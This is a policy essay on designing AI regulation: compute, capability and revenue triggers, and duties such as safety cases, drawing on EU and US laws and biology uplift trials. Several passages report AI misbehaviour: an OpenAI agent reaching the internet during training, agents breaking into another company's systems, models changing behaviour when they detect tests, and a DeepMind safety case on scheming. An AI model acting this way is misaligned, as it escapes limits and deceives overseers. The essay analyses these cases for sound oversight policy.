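*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares these measures by when the result can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. Timing affects feasibility because a developer cannot take special care over its training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied. Outside verification matters because companies may otherwise decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. New York City let employers judge whether its law on hiring software covered them, and when Wright and colleagues checked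 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

### What a compute threshold measures

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The developer can do this calculation before training starts.

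In practice, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much.

Outsiders can check the figure fairly easily if the developer rents its chips, because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. They have much less information if the developer owns its chips or splits the work among several providers. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European, American and British schemes all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

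### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Who is covered | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Those whose model took more than 10^25 operations, or whose model the European Commission designates | Enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
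| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as test results or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

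The European threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission had not committed to a revision by April 2026, and the threshold was unchanged in September.

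The United States had a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that contained it. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models can be dangerous even when they are small.

People who want to ban large training runs by treaty disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with numerical limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest would forbid runs smaller than those used to train many models that anyone can already download.

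### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has long experience of regulating computers with numerical speed limits. It required licences to export fast machines because they could help a foreign military design weapons or break codes. From 1991 it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula based on their processors' peak speed. The table's limits from 1996 onward applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

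| Date set or announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195, the American and Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500, the revised definition |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers; 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military; 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
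| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. Congress had given itself 180 days to consider some of the increases, a long time when processors improved every few months. It later cut the period to 60 days.

Raising the limits kept the rule feasible because manufacturers could keep selling ordinary computers abroad. But the government based each new limit mainly on what the market would soon offer. Congress's auditors complained that the government had not properly studied what a foreign military could do with the newly exportable computers. They also pointed out that a buyer could link many machines below the limit into one fast cluster.

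In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives the vector processors typical of supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, and the department has raised this limit several times too.

The US controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 had a different problem, which was that a company could avoid them by designing a chip to stay under one limit. They covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of a restricted chip but slower connections. A year later the government dropped the connection test and wrote new measures. A developer facing a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations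 could similarly stop at 9 × 10^24.

### More developers above the line

A fixed threshold gradually covers companies that its drafters never had in mind. Training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or grown fourfold a year, according to Ansari's survey of hardware controls. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will be a sixteenth of the compute used to train the largest models in two years.

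Counts of the models above 10^25 vary. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30, a second-hand figure from the research group Epoch AI. A month earlier, the same site had reported 12 "notable" models from Epoch's database, so the two figures probably differ mostly because of what they include. Far fewer models have passed 10^26, though there is no complete count because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first.

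The forecasts show steeper growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the European threshold within months.

By 2028 a company that trains a model at 10^25 FLOP will be far behind the frontier, but under the present text it will owe the same risk assessments and security measures as the leading companies. These duties may be impractical for a small company. The rule may also be impractical for the regulator to enforce. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On Kumar and Manning's forecast, each staff member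 would have between three and eight models to monitor.

### Dangerous models below the line

The same threshold can also be too high. As developers find better training methods, they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a model first gains a dangerous ability after 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can reach the same ability two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations (10^26 ÷ 3²).

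| Years after the first such model | Operations needed if efficiency improves 3× a year | Operations needed if it improves 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

New models with this ability can fall below the European threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster rate. The Californian threshold would fail to cover efficient imitators almost from the start.

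The top rate may hold for particular skills over short periods, but it is hard to believe over several years. It implies that a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Even at the bottom rate, the European threshold would start to miss models as capable as the 10^26 one after about two years, and that threshold is already three years old.

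A developer can also use less computation in training and make up for it when people use the model, by having it reason at greater length or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. None of the three laws counts computation at the time of use. Adding it would be awkward because the amount depends on each customer and each task, and the developer may not know it in advance. The extra cost limits what a criminal with little money can do, but it would hardly stop a government.

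Developers can get around the threshold with less computation through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. By the sixfold rule, training the original Alibaba model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning added very little, so the total stayed below every threshold in the three laws.

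New York's legislature anticipated this problem. Its first version of the RAISE Act also covered distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) omits that provision. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold but does not mention the compute used to train a model's teacher. The old provision would have been hard to enforce against anyone who secretly distilled a competitor's model, but it would at least have bound honest developers.

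### Thresholds that move

One answer to the first problem is to let the threshold rise. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 as a threshold meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A law could raise the threshold automatically by covering, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected such a definition to capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

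This keeps the duties on companies that can probably bear them, but it makes the second problem worse. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the 10^26 at which the ability first appears. The threshold rises fourfold a year with the frontier, while the compute needed for the ability falls threefold, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 12 a year and closes after about 11 months. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would have covered the ability for more than twice as long.

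A relative threshold is also harder to check than a fixed one, because a company can't compare its own run with a rival's secret run. Somebody has to collect the figures and publish the current limit before companies start training.

*The Closing Window* draws the opposite conclusion from the same trends. It argues that if developers can build catastrophically dangerous models below the threshold, the threshold must come down. A falling threshold would cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually people training models at home. A consumer graphics card doing 10^14 useful operations a second does about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a year of training on that card could produce an ability that once took 10^26 operations in nine or ten years' time. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, it would take two and a half years to reach that point.

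Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the duty it triggers. A duty to look for unknown dangers should apply to the largest training runs, so its threshold can rise as those runs grow. If the duty is to contain a known danger, the threshold has to fall as smaller runs become able to produce that danger, and the drafter has to ask at what point the rule would cover people who cannot comply.

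### Triggers based on ability or use

A capability threshold doesn't have to be lowered as training becomes more efficient, because it applies however little compute went into the model. It can still become outdated if models become too capable for the tests to measure, or if a level of ability that was alarming one year is freely available the next.

The main weakness of a capability threshold is timing. A developer often has to build a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and by then it is too late for any duty about how to train it. Outsiders can repeat the tests if the developer gives them access, but the tests may not settle whether the model is dangerous. It would also be absurd to require every developer in the world to run biological weapons tests on every model, so a capability threshold needs some easier way to choose which models to test.

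SB 53 leaves much of the choice of trigger to the companies. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and comply with a framework in which it defines its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. This duty is almost guaranteed to be feasible, because each company can choose thresholds it knows how to test. Because of that freedom, two companies with equally dangerous models may have quite different obligations.

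Drafters can also base the trigger on the number of users. The EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in Europe. A user threshold suits harms that grow with use, such as bad hiring decisions, and a company that runs its own service already has the figures. But the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it, and a powerful model that a company uses only internally has no customers to count.

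### Size and spending

Revenue is the easiest of these triggers to verify, because companies already keep audited accounts. It is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it gives some indication of whether the developer can afford to comply, even as the technology changes. More companies will pass $500 million as the industry grows, and those that do will have the money for lawyers and security staff.

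SB 53's revenue test may leave out important companies. It is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, but a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, partly because DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model. Such measures can also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

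Training cost seems closer to the danger, but a dollar threshold goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because the price of each operation falls as well as the number required. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of $100 million for training a model. The first version of the RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to Alston & Bird. Training cost is also open to argument, because a developer that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to charge to each model, and one that buys compute from a partner at a discount may appear to have spent much less than its compute was worth.

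New York's amendment to the RAISE Act replaced its spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties. A company operating in both states now has one definition to follow, which makes compliance more feasible. However, a developer with large spending and small revenue has moved to the lighter tier.

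### Combining triggers

When a rule has two triggers, whether it requires both or either one matters as much as the triggers themselves. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that pass both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. A developer that passes only the compute threshold still has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a full safety framework. This is a sensible way to spare small companies. It also means that a developer below the compute threshold isn't covered, however dangerous its models are. The legislature knew this, and found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

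Joining triggers with *or* has the opposite effect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers by their capability, their autonomy, the stakes of the field they are used in, and their declared purpose and safety record. Each system goes into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. Training compute can move a system up but never down, and tests for dangerous abilities count most at the boundary of the top tier. Toh and Jain designed the scheme to decide who may use a system, but the same logic would work for developers' duties.

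Such a rule is much harder to evade, because a developer that uses less compute still has to pass the other tests. It is also easier to trigger by mistake, since an error in any of the four measures can put a harmless system in the top tier, and someone has to measure all four. The European law is a milder version, under which most models qualify by compute and the Commission can add others. Its protection against small dangerous models therefore depends heavily on whether 36 people notice them.

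### A cheap first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it exempts nearly all developers, who fall far below 10^25 FLOP and can confirm this in an afternoon without testing their models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only trigger, but that if lawmakers use it, it may work best as an easy way to find developers who deserve a closer look. The largest training runs also tend to produce new abilities first, so a regulator that watches a few companies can get some warning of what many others will soon be able to do.

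Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, gave the best-known reply in 2024. According to Ansari's summary, she held that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Hooker thought that if governments kept compute thresholds at all, they should make them adjustable and combine them with other measures of risk.

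DeepSeek's R1 gives some support to both sides. Its base model used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. R1 still came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, so Hooker is right that the threshold can miss a model near the frontier. But OpenAI had shown a preview of o1 four months before R1's release. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, but the usual estimate for GPT-4, an earlier model, is about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. A regulator watching only the developers above the threshold would probably have seen this kind of reasoning in time to prepare for R1.

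Four months is enough time to warn people and run tests, but hardly enough to pass a law. A drafter can therefore use compute to trigger duties that do little harm if they apply to the wrong company, such as telling a regulator about a planned training run. Expensive duties, such as protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service, should depend on what the model can do, and should be in the rule before a smaller developer catches up.

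## Writing a duty that can still be met

A triggered rule imposes a duty on the developer, and a drafter can write several different duties for the same aim. If the aim is to stop a model from helping a novice make a dangerous virus, the duty could require a specific method, a specific result, or the best available practice. It could also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

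| Form of duty | Example | After a jump in capabilities | How a breach comes to light | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Run a filter of a stated design on every request | Still easy to obey, but the filter may no longer stop anyone | An inspector checks whether the filter is running | Run a weak or neglected filter |
| Result | Give no novice significant help with a virus | Still the right aim, but perhaps impossible to guarantee | Through a measurement if one exists, otherwise after the harm | Prepare the model for the official test |
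| Best available practice | Use safeguards as strong as the best in the industry | Tightens when the leading company improves, but may still fall short | Experts compare developers | Agree with competitors not to improve |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the model is acceptably safe | The developer must write a new argument and may not find a sound one | A reviewer finds the argument missing or unconvincing | Write to persuade and leave out awkward evidence |

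A duty to use a particular method is the easiest kind to inspect, but it goes out of date quickly. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat. A law requiring developers to read this reasoning would do little good if models stopped writing such intentions down, and it would be impossible to obey if models began to reason without words.

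A duty to achieve a result holds up better over time if somebody can measure the result. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which an inspector could time. But the measurement has to cover the right period. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent found a way to reach the internet during training. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. A 35-second limit would have shortened only the time between the decision to stop and the stop itself.

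When a rule depends on measured results, people may also be tempted to improve the measurement without improving what it is meant to track. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model may also behave differently during a test, even if nobody programmed it to, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

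A duty to follow the best available practice is rarely impossible, since somebody is already doing what it requires, though a small company may find the leader's practice too expensive. But the whole industry may be behind. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings, because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An American appeal court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt an available device. Companies may also deliberately keep the best practice from improving. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the major carmakers for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it.

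### When tests stop giving answers

The quickest biology tests for AI models are exam questions. A model that fails them is unlikely to teach anyone to make a virus, so a developer can make a fairly strong case for safety with little effort by reporting a low score. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may be dangerous or may only be good at answering exam questions.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low, though the tests alone weren't strong evidence that it was high. A duty to prove a model safe by testing was easy to meet when models were weak, but became impossible to meet with those tests as models improved, even though its wording stayed the same.

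Developers can get better evidence from uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to an AI model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects Anthropic's results. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, people with the model scored 1.82 times as high as people without it on written laboratory protocols. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its lower biological threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. With a later model, the ratio was 1.97, and ruling out the higher threshold had become "less clear".

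However, written plans may not translate into laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to more than 17%, but participants did not have to do laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive.

### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get past this problem and called the results ambiguous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, and its results illustrate the difficulty.

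The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Together, the five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols and no training except in safety and in using AI. They also had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

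Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

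Suppose a law had allowed a release only if the developer could show that its model did not double a novice's chance of success. The plausible range runs from making success less likely to more than doubling it, so this trial would not have let the developer prove compliance or a regulator prove a breach. A larger trial would help, but it would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

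Other developers have the same problem. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a biology trial that was hard to interpret because it had a small sample and one outlier. Uncertainty matters more for Beam than for most models because Reflection released its weights and can't take them back if a later trial reveals a danger. Combining small trials won't easily solve this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly, because some come from written tests and others from real laboratories.

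### Results that arrive after the next model

Hong and colleagues' participants started work on 26 June 2025 and finished on 22 August. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 34 weeks after they started. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6.

Suppose a developer starts a trial on the day it releases a model. The number of newer models released by the time the result arrives is the length of the trial divided by the interval between releases, rounded down.

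| Evidence | Weeks from release to result | Newer models, with a release every 26 weeks | Newer models, with a release every 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory sessions only | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of the trial to published paper | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with 12 weeks of preparation | 46 | 1 | 3 |

A developer that pays for a trial can see the data before publication, so its delay might be nearer to 12 weeks than 34. It could meet the duty by waiting for the result before releasing the model, but losing about three months on every generation could endanger the developer unless competitors also had to wait.

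OpenAI has responded with faster, automated tests. Its *updating our preparedness framework* explains that the company built them to keep up because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Experts still run slower studies to check that the quick tests measure the right things. Models now pass the quick tests, so these aren't enough on their own. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous requests, points out that uplift studies are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so they can't replace the quick tests either.

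A drafter can require the developer to apply stronger safeguards immediately if a quick test cannot rule out danger, and let the developer relax them if a slow trial later shows that the danger was small. Nobody then has to prove a model safe by a deadline too short for the research. Anthropic did something close to this with its level-3 safeguards. But the approach depends on the stronger safeguards already existing, because otherwise the duty to apply them would also be impossible to meet.

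### Europe's duties without standards

The European Union wrote duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, before anyone had agreed what obeying them involved. The AI Act requires these systems to have, for example, an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Technical standards were supposed to turn such phrases into requirements an engineer could check, and a company that followed the official standards would be legally presumed to comply.

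The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined the standards as they stood that January, when only the quality management standard had completed its public consultation. The standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias were still confidential working drafts. The European standards bodies had shortened their procedures for the most delayed drafts and hoped to finish by the end of 2026, several months after companies would have needed them.

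Legislators postponed the duties six days before they were due to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

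Some companies would have met the original duty by interpreting the Act for themselves and guessing right. But no company could have known whether it was complying, and a cautious one might have spent heavily on measures that the standards later made unnecessary. The delay fixed this, but job applicants and borrowers will wait sixteen months longer for protection.

The European Commission had first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That approach ties the duty to the means of meeting it, and the final dates discourage companies from stalling the committees that write the standards. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but may again arrive before the standards are ready.

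### A product that changes after it is sold

Even finished standards may not suit AI, because the AI Act borrows its method from product safety law, which works for products that change little after they are assessed. A manufacturer assesses a kettle before selling it, declares that it meets the requirements, and then sells thousands of identical copies.

An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, may keep changing after it is sold. Suppose an employer buys an agent to sort job applications. Over the following months, the agent builds up a memory of past decisions, its supplier replaces the underlying model, and the employer connects it to a new database. Nannini and colleagues describe legal scholarship arguing that the EU AI Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved. None of these assumptions fits this agent well.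 Under the Act, an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance is a "substantial modification", and someone must assess the system again. If the agent's behaviour drifts a little every day, it is hard to tell when a substantial modification has occurred.

The charge is only partly fair. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. A supplier can describe planned changes in its first assessment so that they do not count as substantial modifications. Suppliers must also monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The problem is therefore mainly changes that nobody planned or can trace. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

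That makes the duty impossible to meet with one design, but the supplier may still be able to meet it by limiting the agent's memory, logging its changes, or selling it for a less sensitive use. If customers only want agents that learn freely, the supplier may lose most of its sales this way, though that might be the right outcome if nobody can tell how such an agent treats applicants.

### Can a rule bring about what it demands?

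People who favour strict rules can reasonably argue that a duty that is impossible today may lead somebody to invent a way of meeting it, because companies spend money on problems they have to solve. Safety technology would improve more slowly if legislators only asked for what companies could already do. Lawyers call a rule technology-forcing if it requires something companies can't yet do.

The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% a year later. No production car could meet these limits. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main author of the law, argued that public health should determine the standards and that industry would have to catch up. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car that violated them, more than most cars cost.

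The law also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the limits by a year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The carmakers applied in 1972 and the EPA refused. A federal appeal court sent the decision back in February 1973, partly because wrongly refusing a delay might do the economy more damage than wrongly granting one. The EPA then gave the carmakers an extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. It postponed the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits again in 1975, and Congress granted further delays in 1974 and 1977.

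| Pollutant | Limit, in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when the limit applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994, after a limit of 1.0 in 1981 |

Carmakers missed all of the law's original deadlines, but its interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975. General Motors had warned that fitting converters to all its 1975 cars might stop production. A converter passes the exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the metals, so the EPA also required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. By 1981 most manufacturers were using a more advanced converter that dealt with all three pollutants.

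The manufacturers were probably partly sincere when they said the limits were impossible to meet, since the nitrogen oxide limit took two decades to achieve. But their claim became much weaker when Honda, which wanted to gain market share, built a small engine that met the 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a converter.

AI lacks some of the conditions behind this success. A laboratory could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile, but a trial with 153 people was inconclusive about whether AI makes novices more dangerous. Engineers had known for years how a converter might work and mostly had to make it cheap and durable. Nobody has a comparable prototype for SL5, RAND's highest security level. The American limits also applied to every car sold in the United States, including imports, so carmakers that obeyed them did not lose the market to foreign competitors.

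The argument works better for safeguards that already exist in a crude form, such as the filters that Anthropic improved to comply with its own policy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and concludes that the prospect of regulation can lead firms to build up their capacity for responsible AI work. Most of those studies used interviews, so they are better evidence of what practitioners think than of what a deadline would achieve. Deng and colleagues also want rules that companies can put into practice, with less weight on procedural compliance.

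A drafter who wants to force new technology should therefore copy the extension clause and the interim limits as well as the ambitious target. With only the target, the EPA would have had to choose between shutting down the car industry and ignoring the law. The interim limits gave companies a difficult but achievable standard to meet in the meantime.

### Safety cases

British nuclear regulators began requiring safety cases in 1965, and the practice then spread to other dangerous industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that the method belongs to goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator shows how it will meet that goal in its own circumstances. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise have to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

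This suits a technology that changes quickly. The developer of a weak model can rely on tests showing that it cannot help a novice, while the developer of a stronger one can meet the same duty by pointing to filters, monitoring and limits on access. Anthropic's current policy asks developers for a "strong argument" instead of listing safeguards by level, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for that choice.

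OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release.

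The guidelines also address the temptation to write a one-sided argument. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior managers then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. The documents should also cover whether a model notices it is being tested and changes its behaviour. If staff find a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, they should pause the affected training runs.

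Without such precautions, a safety case may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its authors already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

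Feakins and colleagues see a related fault in many AI safety cases, which argue that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers rely on decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests, and would never call an aircraft safe just because it hadn't crashed during trials. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a developer should begin its safety case before training, as OpenAI now proposes, and keep it up to date while the model is in use.

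### Who decides that an argument is good enough

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at concealment as the best humans to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. In a detailed outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praised the safety case's clarity but found serious gaps.

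DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also doubted that severe harm requires skilled concealment. Two major software failures involved no concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A related paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), adds that DeepMind's test results only weakly supported its stronger claims about what Gemini could not do.

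DeepMind could reasonably dispute some of this. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a model causing one deliberately might still have to hide its actions from the people who approve changes. The CrowdStrike example is harder to dispute because a single approved change did so much damage. Competent people could read the same documents and disagree about whether DeepMind had made its case.

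Reviews also take time. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on this one, and the review appeared roughly a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator that required such a review before every release would need many more reviewers, who would face the same timing problem as the biologists.

Anthropic admits that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a step in that direction. Four outside organisations, including METR, assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under a protocol that covers conflicts of interest, publication and disputes.

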